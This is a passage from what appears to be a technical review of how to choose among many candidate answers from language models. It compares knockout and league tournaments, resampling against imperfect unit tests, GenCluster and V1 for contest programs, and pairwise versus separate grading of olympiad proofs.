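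The example breaks the second assumption of the knockout theorem, because the judge picks a correct answer over a persuasive one only 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues call the assumption restrictive and "non-robust" because it covers every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. An operator would have trouble noticing the problem, because the judge still picks the correct answer in 79% of matches against a randomly drawn incorrect one, compared with 80% if there were no persuasive answers.

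A league has the same weakness, as shown earlier. Persuasive answers have an average win rate of 0.80 and correct ones 0.70, so with enough comparisons a league returns a persuasive answer whenever the pool contains one. 28% of pools of 32 and 92% of pools of 256 do. A majority vote would hardly be affected, because the persuasive answers have only 1% of the votes. In a large pool, the correct answer wins as long as no single ordinary wrong answer has more than 30%.

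### Resampling until a candidate passes

A similar problem arises when a system checks candidates one at a time and returns the first that passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this method with checks that sometimes accept wrong answers. If a sample has probability a of being correct and passing, and probability b of being wrong and passing, the first candidate to pass is correct with probability a/(a + b). Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one passes but doesn't change this ratio.

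They tested the idea on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the check, and the much longer test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which passing programs were really correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers from a list. One incorrect program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

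Weaker models produced more of these false positives. On both benchmarks, some models' programs that passed the original tests were still less accurate than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. No number of attempts would let those models match GPT-4o by resampling. The models are now old, but the ceiling a/(a + b) applies to any model and any check with false positives.

Accuracy can also fall as the limit on attempts rises, even though the ratio is constant for each task. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be a false positive.

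Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best limit on attempts when a correct program scores 1 point, a false positive loses a fixed number of points and returning nothing scores 0. With a penalty of 4, accepting a passing program raises the expected score only if the program is more than 80% likely to be correct. The best limit was then at most five attempts for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even when the score ignored the computation used. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. At lower penalties, the results varied by model. The false-positive rate rose sharply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which made much higher limits worthwhile for them. The researchers found no explanation for the difference.

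These experiments used human-written tests that accept or reject each program, which Stroebl and colleagues distinguish from ranking candidates against one another. A larger pool affects the two procedures differently. Suppose a check accepts every correct or persuasive answer in the example above and rejects every ordinary wrong one. The first accepted answer is then correct 30 times out of 31 (97%), whether the system can draw up to 32 samples or up to 1,024. The bracket gets worse over the same range because each extra round favours the persuasive answers again.

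A check closer to the judge in the example would also accept 20% of ordinary wrong answers and only 80% of correct ones. The first answer it accepted would then be correct 62% of the time. The knockout is correct more often than that with 8 to 256 candidates, but not with 512 or more.

### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

Supporters of pairwise judging reply that a wrong answer is less likely to mislead a judge that sees a correct one beside it. Chen and colleagues liken the persuasive answer that defeats a league to one that a scoring model rates too highly, which defeats best-of-N, the method that returns the highest-scoring candidate. But they consider comparisons more accurate and reliable than separate scores, and say that common practice and extensive evidence support this. On that view, the league's assumption is easier to satisfy than that of best-of-N, which would need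 a perfect scorer for a similar guarantee.

Guan and Du explain why comparison might help. A problem from the Harvard-MIT tournament asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution gave 8 and the other gave 56, the correct answer. Both used the same forbidden neighbours and listed the arrangements in nearly the same way, but the first omitted the multiplication by seven for the possible positions of the number 7. The first solution looks complete when read alone, but a judge who sees both can compare them at the one step where they differ. Four of the five judges preferred the correct solution.

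This argument is strongest when a mistake shows up as a difference between the two answers. It's weaker when the wrong answer is better written, or when the judge is prone to the same error that produced it, because the comparison then provides nothing that would change the judge's verdict.

Even a modest improvement would help with pools of ordinary size. If seeing both answers lowers the chance that a persuasive answer beats a correct one from 80% to 60%, and the rest of the example stays the same, the knockout's success rate peaks at 92% with 128 candidates and is still 91% with 256. But the second assumption still fails, so the rate falls towards zero as the bracket grows. The decline disappears only if the judge prefers the correct answer more than half the time, even against its most persuasive rival.

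## Choosing programs with a limited number of comparisons

Programming contests suit the study of selection because hidden tests show afterwards whether the chosen program was right. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a plain vote can't count matching answers, but a system can run the programs and compare their behaviour. GenCluster groups programs by behaviour before it compares them. V1 compares programs in pairs and uses the early results to choose which pairs to judge next.

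### Grouping programs by behaviour

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* describes GenCluster, which researchers at the chip company NVIDIA tested on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into 39 subtasks. For each subtask, gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, wrote 5,000 programs. GenCluster then ranked them in five steps:

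1. The model writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. GenCluster keeps inputs that at least 75% of the validators accept, until it has 100.
2. It runs every candidate on all 100 inputs and groups the programs that give exactly the same outputs. It drops any group that returns an empty output, for instance because of a crash.
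3. It takes the program with the longest reasoning from each group as the group's representative.
4. Each representative plays ten games against those of randomly drawn groups. In each game, the model reads both programs and picks the better one. The order in the prompt is random.
5. It ranks the groups by their number of wins.

Grouping programs by behaviour (behavioural clustering) doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. If two programs give different outputs on a valid input, at least one is normally wrong, but the input doesn't show which, so the judge has to decide.

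Using more inputs makes each group more likely to contain only correct or only incorrect programs, but it also produces more groups, which makes a correct one harder to find. Even 100 inputs can miss a rare case, so an incorrect program can share a group with correct ones.

### Tournament wins against other rules

The next table compares GenCluster with other methods of choosing from the same 5,000 programs per subtask. Each method was limited to 50 submissions per problem.

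| Selection rule | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no groups | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random programs, no groups | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs are most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament with random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament ranked by the judge's average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

GenCluster scored 10 points above the best silver medallist, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported 533.29 points at the same contest, using a method it did not disclose.

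Putting the largest groups first is a majority vote on behaviour, and it did no better than choosing at random. Correct programs are rare on the hardest subtasks, so the programs in a large group often share the same mistake. Counting votes separately for each test output helped only slightly.

Reasoning length was a poor guide across the whole pool but useful within a group. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning as the group's representative added 40 points over choosing one at random. Ranking by wins and ranking by average score differed by less than six points, and both figures appear to come from a single run, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

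GenCluster's score rose with the number of games per group and levelled off at about ten, which its developers suggest may reflect the limits of the judge. Chen and colleagues' league levelled off at four or five opponents, but it had only 16 candidates and used four judge calls per match.

The tournament used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing the programs did. A larger pool also raised the score, which was 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask and 114 points higher with 5,000.

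### Fifty submissions per problem

The contest allows 50 submissions per problem and counts the best score on each subtask. GenCluster starts with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and submits one program at a time from the top-ranked groups. Once a program earns full marks on a subtask, GenCluster skips that subtask's remaining groups.

The official grader therefore acts as a verifier that GenCluster can use up to 300 times across the contest, or about eight times per subtask. The tournament only has to rank a correct group high enough for GenCluster to submit it before it runs out of submissions.

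All the rules in the table had the same allowance, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do with a single submission. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program in the pool was in one of the 50 top-ranked groups. That is a lenient test, because the 50 submissions must cover every subtask of a problem. The gap between GenCluster's score and the best possible score from the same pool widened as the pool grew, so selection failures lost more points in larger pools.

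### V1's schedule

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) study the harder case, in which a system must return one program without any feedback from a grader. The same model writes and judges the candidates. The researchers also train a model for both jobs together, but the results here come from models without that training.

The pool has N = 8 or 16 candidates, and the budget is N, 2N or 3N comparisons. For 16 candidates, that means 16, 32 or 48 comparisons, while a full round robin would take 120. The schedule has two phases.

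The coverage phase gives every candidate at least two opponents. It first pairs candidates at random, so that each is compared once. It then matches each candidate that still needs an opponent with the available candidate whose rating is closest. Two matches each for 16 candidates take 16 comparisons, so a budget of N comparisons for N candidates runs out at the end of this phase.

The Swiss phase uses the remaining comparisons. In each round, the algorithm sorts the candidates by rating and works down from the top. It pairs each free candidate with the one closest in rating among the next eight places, then updates the ratings after the judge's verdicts. With 16 candidates, a round takes about eight comparisons, so a budget of 2N comparisons allows about two Swiss rounds and 3N allows about four.

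In the detailed algorithm from Singh and colleagues, these rounds pair candidates by closest rating and use earlier meetings only to break ties, although they say that the rounds favour pairs that haven't met before. Because the list is sorted, the closest candidate is normally the next free one, so the window of eight places matters mainly when several candidates have the same rating. Two neighbours can also meet again, which helps little if the judge repeats its mistakes.

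### Ratings weighted by the judge's scores

For each match, the judge gives both programs a score from 1 to 10, and the higher score wins. The rating is a win rate in which one-sided results count for more:

rating of i = Σ(w × v) / Σw, with w = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, 0.1).

Here r_i and r_j are the two scores in a match, and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The sums run over all the candidate's matches. Ties still count a little because the minimum weight is 0.1.

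Suppose a program wins one match 9–3 and loses another 6–7. The weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so its rating is 0.67 / 0.78 = 0.86, although it won only half its matches. Weighting by margin is sensible if a wide margin means that the judge has found a real fault, but it magnifies the error if the judge is confidently wrong. A program that loses one match 3–9 and wins five matches 7–6 has a rating of 0.45. It ranks below a program with the opposite record, one 9–3 win and five 6–7 losses, which has a rating of 0.55.

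### Gains by benchmark

Singh and colleagues compared V1 with separate scoring, in which the same model rates each candidate once, by itself, on the same 1-to-10 scale. The table shows the gains for pools of 16 candidates, or 8 on SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bug reports from Python projects, while LiveCodeBench and CodeContests are collections of contest problems. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

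| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Gain over separate scoring | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 points | 12 |
| CodeContests | 165 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 points | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 279 | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 points | 24 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 279 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 points | 12 |
| Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament | 30 | GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 points | 3 |
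| Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament | 30 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 points | 2 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 points | 15 |

The largest percentage gain is the least certain, because it amounts to a difference of three problems. On SWE-bench Lite, the judge saw only the bug report and the proposed code changes. Choosing with V1 fixed 33.3% of the bugs, compared with 28.3% when the judge scored each candidate separately and 26.3% when the first candidate was taken.

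V1 helped most on difficult problems. GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.2% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench-v6 with a single program and 63.9% with V1 and a budget of 3N. It already solved 99.3% of the easy problems with a single program.

Separate scoring used fewer calls in these comparisons. Singh and colleagues also ran a test that gave each method 64 calls, counting both writing and judging. V1 used 16 calls to write programs and 48 to compare them, while separate scoring used 32 to write programs and 32 to rate each one once. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V1 averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks and separate scoring averaged about 33%.

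They also compared V1 with recursive self-aggregation, which gives the model four of its own solutions at a time and asks it to combine them into a better one. They ran self-aggregation for ten rounds with 16 solutions per round, or 160 calls after the first pool. On LiveCodeBench-v6, V1 reached 76% with 48 comparisons, more than self-aggregation reached in any round. Coverage fell with each round because the rewriting lost some correct programs.

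Pairwise judging can be combined with self-aggregation. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Singh and colleagues used pairwise judging after every second round of self-aggregation to keep the best eight of 16 solutions. The combination reached 93.3% accuracy in less time than self-aggregation alone needed for a similar result.

### Ties under separate scoring

Separate scoring often failed because the judge gave nearly every program full marks. On one LiveCodeBench problem, 14 of the 16 programs were correct, yet separate scoring chose one of the two incorrect ones. Fifteen programs had scored 10 out of 10, and the tie-break picked the first in the list. That program checked the last character inside a stretch of text instead of the first one after it. The pairwise ranking put both incorrect programs at the bottom.

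Comparison can also do worse than separate scoring. On another problem, only one of 16 programs was correct, and the pairwise ranking put it last. Separate scoring gave all 16 full marks and chose the correct one only because it came first in the list. In a SWE-bench example, the judge preferred a longer change spanning two files to a short, correct one. The longer change looked more thorough but broke something else.

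These ties leave it unclear whether V1's advantage comes from comparing programs or from having more ways to separate them. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) helps answer this by testing comparisons against repeated ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and judged 20 programs for each of 192 contest problems. On the 64 hardest problems, 11% of the programs were correct, and half of the problems had at least one correct program. Comparing each program with four random opponents took 40 calls per problem and led to a correct choice on 23% of these problems. Rating each program 14 times took 280 calls per problem and led to a correct choice on 26%.

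That difference is about two problems, so the methods were about equally accurate on the original pool, but comparison used one seventh of the calls. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the 50% their full system reached, but that system also rewrites the programs between rounds. In their separate test on 500 pairs, the judge was right 86% of the time when it compared programs and 59% when it rated them separately. Repeated ratings may have narrowed that gap by breaking ties.

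### Random opponents and close opponents

GenCluster draws opponents at random, while V1 favors closely matched ones. Singh and colleagues compared V1 with random pairing on LiveCodeBench-v6, using GPT-OSS-20B and 3N comparisons for each method. V1 scored 76.3% and random pairing 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131. This is thin evidence because it comes from one model on one benchmark, and close matching may not account for the whole difference. If the baseline drew all its pairs without constraints, some programs would have had far fewer matches than others, an imbalance that V1's coverage phase prevents.

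There are good theoretical reasons to match candidates of similar strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a match gives about the difference in strength is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one candidate's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 when the candidates are equally strong and about 0.105 when their strengths differ by two points, so a match between equals is about 2.4 times as informative.

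Close pairing also compares the leader with its strongest rivals. With 48 random pairs among 16 candidates, the two best programs have only a 40% chance of being compared. V1 usually pairs the top two in each Swiss round, but it also pairs the bottom two, which helps rank the whole pool but does little to identify the winner.

Close pairing is more sensitive to early mistakes. With random pairing, a wrong verdict in the first match doesn't affect later pairings, so it is just one bad result among about six. In V1, a good program that loses its first match is next paired with other low-rated programs. It will probably beat them and move back up the ratings, but a budget of 2N leaves only about two Swiss rounds for this. An incorrect program that wins its early matches by luck meets strong opponents sooner, so that mistake is easier to correct. Requiring two opponents before the Swiss phase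 reduces the risk, but the second opponent already depends on the first result.

A win rate also ignores the strength of the opponents. Zhou and colleagues use Bradley–Terry ratings for this reason, since a program compared with only four random opponents may happen to get weak or strong ones. V1 doesn't adjust for opponent strength, although its schedule is designed to pair strong programs with each other. A leader's rating can therefore fall in close matches while a weaker program's rating rises against weak opponents. Later rounds can correct this by comparing the two programs directly, if enough of the budget remains.

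With enough rounds, a Swiss schedule can give the same result as a round robin, which compares every pair. *WATERFALL* (2026) tested both on saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training. Both schedules put the same three checkpoints on top. The Swiss schedule cost $8.48, and the round robin cost $15.40.

### Rating ladders with no fixed end

GenCluster and V1 stop when they reach the operator's limit on comparisons. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a tournament with Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss. New hypotheses keep entering the tournament, so it has no set end, and a supervising agent decides when to stop. The top ratings were still rising at the end of the runs. But the system's own judge produces these ratings, so they aren't independent evidence that the hypotheses improved or that more computation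 was worthwhile.

*Robin* (2025), which also ranks scientific hypotheses by comparison, instead limits the number of comparisons to 300. It compares every pair in pools of up to 25 hypotheses and draws 300 random pairs for larger pools. With 100 hypotheses, each one is in six comparisons on average.

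## Choosing mathematical proofs

GenCluster runs its candidate programs and groups those that behave alike, but written proofs can't be run. Proofs of the same theorem reach the same conclusion in different words, so a majority vote can't choose between them. A judge has to read the arguments, either comparing proofs in pairs or grading each one separately. Three studies from 2025 tested both approaches, and each got a different result.

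### Correct answers with invalid proofs

Some competition problems ask for a number or a formula, so a majority vote could select the most common answer, but the proof that comes with it may still be worthless. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of seven points, according to *What Will the IMO Tell Us About AI Math Capabilities* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

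In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often a correct final answer comes with an invalid proof. They collected solutions with correct final answers to 112 competition problems, and human experts checked the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found the right answer about equally often, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

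Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, give an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. The problem asks for which positive integers k the sum

S = C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k

is divisible by n + 1 for every positive n. The answer is all even k, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B found it. To prove that even k work, the model took a polygon with n + 1 corners, marked one corner and coloured the others in one of S permitted ways. Rotating such a polygon gives n + 1 different ones, so the total number of polygons is a multiple of n + 1. The model then claimed that this total is S. But the mark can be on any of the n + 1 corners, so the total is (n + 1) × S, which is a multiple of n + 1 whatever S is.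 The argument proves nothing about S.

GPT-5 accepted this proof when asked to judge it. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs in all, 24 for each of two hard USAMO problems. All 48 contained a critical error, and GPT-5 accepted seven. It was right 85% of the time, even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Giving it a reference solution or taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this.

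Incorrect proofs rarely come with a warning. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues examined, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

A formal proof checker would avoid the need for a judge, but in mid-2025 models were much worse at writing formal proofs than proofs in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct English proofs for almost 83% of problems from the Putnam, a US undergraduate competition. The best formal model that Dekoninck and colleagues compared it with proved less than 19%, although they note that Seed-Prover, a private multi-step system, had reached 50%.

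### Comparing every pair in the Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. The thirteen human graders had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They marked a proof correct if it would earn at least five of seven points, and incorrect otherwise. About a tenth of the proofs had two independent graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs independently with probability p, two graders agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%.

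For the selection study, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 152 hard problems and then judged its own work. On 60 of the problems, people graded all eight proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four rules:

- The judge accepts or rejects each proof, and the rule returns any accepted one. This takes eight calls.
- The judge scores each proof from 0 to 7, and the highest score wins. This also takes eight calls.
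- The proofs play a knockout, which takes seven comparisons.
- Every proof meets every other, which takes 28 comparisons. The judge may declare a tie. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into ratings, and the top-rated proof wins.

The last rule, which Dekoninck and colleagues call "Swiss", is actually a full round robin. A Swiss schedule for eight proofs would normally take three rounds and 12 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit probably doesn't change which proof is chosen, because it ranks the proofs in the same order as a count of wins when every pair is compared.

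A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Choosing a proof by judging each one separately raised this to 36%, and comparing every pair in a round robin raised it to 47%. A knockout tournament scored about three percentage points lower than the round robin. These figures are consistent with the 60 fully graded problems, where 47% is 28 problems, so coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct proof) was also at least 47%. Separate judging stopped improving after five proofs per problem, while both kinds of comparison were still improving at eight.

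On a larger set of 134 problems, which excludes 18 affected by a software bug, the round robin improved accuracy by 17 points. Dekoninck and colleagues consider the differences between rules significant because all the rules chose from the same proofs. Using the same proofs does remove one source of noise, but on the 60 problems the round robin beat separate judging by only six or seven problems and the knockout by about two.

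### Grading each proof against a marking scheme

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result a few months later. Its grader, ProofGrader, uses o3 to score each proof separately from 0 to 7, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and never compares proofs. It scores each proof five times and takes the median.

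The marking scheme lists what each step is worth. For one USAMO problem about polynomials, it awards one point for reducing the problem to its smallest case and two points for each of the three main steps after that. It also caps the score of a proof that stops early or has a flawed lemma. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable.

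For the selection test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Three experts scored all 464 proofs, and a selection rule's score was the experts' average score for the proofs it chose. Choosing from all 16 proofs, ProofGrader scored 4.14 points and an o3 judge that only accepted or rejected proofs scored 2.48. Always choosing the proof the experts rated highest would have scored 4.62.

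Ma and colleagues also ran round-robin and knockout tournaments with o3 as the judge. Both selected better proofs than the average in the pool, but ProofGrader selected better ones than either at every pool size they tested. They conclude that a well-informed grader matters more than asking the same judge for repeated pairwise comparisons.

Context clearly improved the grades. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 scored weak proofs about 1.7 points too high and strong ones about 0.8 points lower than it did with that context. Together these errors narrow the gap between weak and strong proofs by roughly 2.5 points, which makes them easier to confuse. Even with full context, ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods but had false central claims.

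### The same proofs with 32 gradings each

In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues reran separate and pairwise judging on both sets of proofs, the 60 pools of eight by o4-mini and the 29 pools of 16 by o3. Their judges were the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. For separate judging, they graded every proof 32 times and averaged the grades. For pairwise judging, they compared every pair and chose the proof with the most wins. They repeated everything with eight random seeds because the results varied a lot.

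Which approach did better depended on the dataset and the judge. Two findings that the earlier studies shared or emphasised also didn't replicate. Choosing proofs by scores from 0 to 7 was no better at finding correct ones than choosing by yes-or-no verdicts, though the chosen proofs earned more points on the 0–7 scale. Adding a reference solution or a marking scheme didn't help either approach, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them.

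The test was too small to detect a modest difference. Only 14 of o3's 29 pools contained a correct proof, meaning one that scored at least six points, so no rule could have chosen correctly on the other 15 problems. Each problem accounts for 3.4 percentage points of accuracy on this dataset.

### Equal numbers of judge calls

The three studies gave separate judging very different budgets. The table shows the calls per problem for the largest pool in each comparison.

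| Study | Proofs per problem | Separate judging | Knockout | Every pair | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 7 | 28 | Pairwise |
| Ma and colleagues | 16 | 80 | 15 | 120 | Separate |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, o4-mini proofs | 8 | 256 | – | 28 | Neither |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, o3 proofs | 16 | 512 | – | 120 | Neither |

In the first study, the knockout used seven calls and separate judging used eight. The knockout chose a correct proof about eight percentage points more often, or on roughly five more problems out of 60, though its prompts were longer.

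The second study also compares a round robin with ProofGrader at an equal number of calls. Both take 55 calls for 11 proofs, and ProofGrader was ahead there too. Ma and colleagues say the pairwise methods need much more computation, which is true of the round robin in large pools. But their knockout over 16 proofs took less than a fifth as many calls as ProofGrader.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that separate judging and the round robin tied, but separate judging used four to nine times as many calls. With the same number of calls as the round robin, it would have averaged 3.5 gradings per proof in the pools of eight and 7.5 in the pools of 16. Separate judging kept improving up to about 32 gradings per proof, so with fewer it would probably have fallen behind. The tie therefore mildly favours pairwise judging. On a related set of proofs, GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 12,700 tokens per grading.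 At that rate, 512 gradings (32 for each of 16 proofs) take 6.5 million tokens for one problem.

Repeated grading also explains why yes-or-no verdicts did badly in the first two studies and well in the third. Suppose two of eight proofs are correct and the judge is right about each proof 81% of the time, which was o4-mini's accuracy on its own proofs. With one verdict per proof, it accepts an average of 1.6 correct proofs and 1.1 incorrect ones. The accepted proofs are tied, and a random choice among them is right 64% of the time. With 32 verdicts per proof, a proof accepted 28 times ranks above one accepted 20 times, so most of the ties disappear.

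If the judge's errors were independent, nine gradings per proof would be enough to choose correctly in more than 99% of such pools. In practice, the gains continued up to 20 or 30 gradings. This suggests that the judges accepted some wrong proofs nearly as often as correct ones, since it takes many gradings to distinguish two proofs with similar acceptance rates.

### Reference solutions and partial credit

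ProofGrader had another advantage besides its five gradings. The experts who scored the proofs worked from the same marking schemes as the grader, though they didn't have to follow them strictly. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its scores agreed less well with the experts'. The original scheme therefore helped ProofGrader partly by showing how these experts would divide up the points. Ma and colleagues' main description of the tournaments doesn't mention a reference solution or marking scheme. If the pairwise judge worked without them, ProofGrader had information that the judge lacked, and the result is weak evidence about whether grading works better than comparing.

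Measuring results in points strengthened this advantage. The best proofs in the 29 pools had an average score of 4.62, or 134 points in total. The 14 pools with a correct proof account for 84 to 98 of those points. The remaining 36 to 50 points, or 27% to 37% of the total, came from problems where every proof was incorrect, so they have no value to someone who needs a valid proof. A rule could earn these points only by picking the failed attempt that had made the most progress, which a marking scheme is designed to measure.

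Reference material helped Mahdavi and colleagues' judges grade single proofs but didn't help them select among proofs. On 429 proofs that experts had graded, a marking scheme raised the share of correct proofs among those GPT-OSS-120B accepted from 74% to 80%. It may not have helped with selection because selection requires only the right order. A judge that scores every proof one point too high still picks the best one.

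A reference solution also exists only if someone has already solved the problem. This is fine for a benchmark, or for training a new model on solved problems. An operator who wants a proof of an unproved statement has to choose among candidate proofs without a reference solution, so ProofGrader's result doesn't apply.

### Instructions, judges and pools

The wording of a judge's prompt can change its behaviour more than any of the differences above. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B grade the same 429 proofs with three different prompts. With a general prompt for checking mathematical solutions, 68% of the proofs the model accepted were correct, and it accepted 67% of the correct proofs. With a strict prompt to reject any unjustified step, 95% of accepted proofs were correct, but the model accepted only 26% of the correct ones. With the prompt from the Open Proof Corpus, 74% of accepted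 proofs were correct, and the model accepted 79% of the correct ones.

The pairwise prompts differed as well. Dekoninck and colleagues told the judge which faults to punish severely, such as calling a step trivial or generalising from a pattern, and which to treat as minor. They also allowed it to declare a tie. Mahdavi and colleagues asked the judge to act as a senior mathematician and pick the best of several students' solutions, without giving criteria. A round robin with one prompt therefore only partly replicates a round robin with the other.

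The studies also differed in whether the judge had written the proofs. In the first two, the judge had written the proofs itself. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested, including o4-mini, judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Ma and colleagues found that o3's grades differed most from the experts' when it graded its own proofs. In the third study, the judges graded proofs that other models had written, so they were less likely to share the writers' errors.

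A judge's accuracy on single proofs poorly predicts how well it would choose from these pools. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marks a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise correct if the text contains a row of three hyphens. The rule classified about 65% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus test set correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. Neither clue helps much in choosing among eight proofs of one problem by one model.

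Errors in the human grades make the results less certain still. If graders mislabel 5% of proofs, about three of the 60 chosen proofs in the first dataset have the wrong label. Such errors affect both approaches, but they make a lead of two or three problems hard to interpret. The standard for a correct proof also differs between the datasets. A proof worth five points counted as correct in the first, but Mahdavi and colleagues counted it as incorrect when they used the second.

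The first study is the closest match for an operator with no reference solution and about one call per proof, and its results favour comparing proofs. With 20 or more gradings per proof, the approach seems to matter less than the choice of judge and prompt. All three studies tested models from 2025 on competition problems, mostly from high-school olympiads, so they don't show how either approach performs on research mathematics.

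### A knockout followed by grading

Mahdavi and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches. A knockout first reduces a large pool to a shortlist, and the judge then grades each shortlisted proof many times. The proof with the highest average grade wins. With 256 proofs, a shortlist of 16 and 32 gradings each, this takes 240 comparisons and 512 gradings. Grading all 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640.

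Stopping the knockout when 16 proofs remain avoids the late rounds, where a correct proof is most likely to meet a persuasive wrong one. This doesn't help if the judge also gives the wrong proof a higher grade.

The evidence for the combination comes mainly from problems with numerical answers, which are easier to check than proofs. On these problems, the combination matched or beat a knockout alone and clearly beat majority voting. With GPT-OSS-120B, it answered every question on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination correctly in all eight runs.

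Mahdavi and colleagues tried the combination on one USAMO problem, which they picked because GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve it. The combination chose a correct proof half the time, and the baseline without the extra computation never did. Because they picked the problem this way, the result shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

### Four attempts at the 2025 Olympiad

Published competition scores also depend on how someone chose among drafts. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on new competitions soon after the problems appear. Its standard procedure for proofs is to have a model write four responses to each problem, have two experts grade each response, and report the average. Nobody selects a draft, so the score estimates what a single attempt would earn.

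The project also tested models on the 2025 IMO. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* describes the top result, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, as coming from "a best-of-4 setting". This could mean that experts graded all four drafts and the best grade counted, or that a model chose one draft before the experts saw any. The first score would reflect the coverage of the pool, while the second would also include the model's selection failures. In Ma and colleagues' pools of 16, the experts' own favourites earned 4.62 points and the yes-or-no judge's choices from the same drafts earned 2.48.

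## Trained pairwise judges and votes by aspect

No schedule can make up for a judge that usually prefers the wrong candidate, so some researchers have tried to make each match more reliable. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge pairs of mathematical solutions. Guan and Du used existing models without further training, but gave each match to five judges with different criteria.

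### Training a judge on tournament records

The standard alternative to a bracket is to return the solution that a reward model scores highest. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other, by minimising

−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred response and r₂ the score of the other. Training uses only the difference between the two, so it doesn't tie a score to a fixed standard of quality. Liu and colleagues argue that the scores are often arbitrary and inconsistent as a result.

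PairJudge RM gives no scores. It reads a problem and two solutions, checks both step by step in writing, and then labels each one correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues built its training data in five steps:

1. They took 859,494 problems from NuminaMath, a collection that runs from school exercises to olympiads, and kept 425,943. They dropped multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, and proof problems, which have no final answer to check.
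2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 24 solutions to each problem.
3. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the solutions in knockout tournaments, but only for problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The 343,000 tournaments produced 2.2 million comparisons.
4. Using the answer key, they kept the 1.3 million comparisons in which Gemini had labelled both solutions correctly.
5. They discarded records that didn't follow the prompt's instructions, which left 432,000.

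They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce these judgments, including the written reasoning. Gemini's part of the work cost about $2,000.

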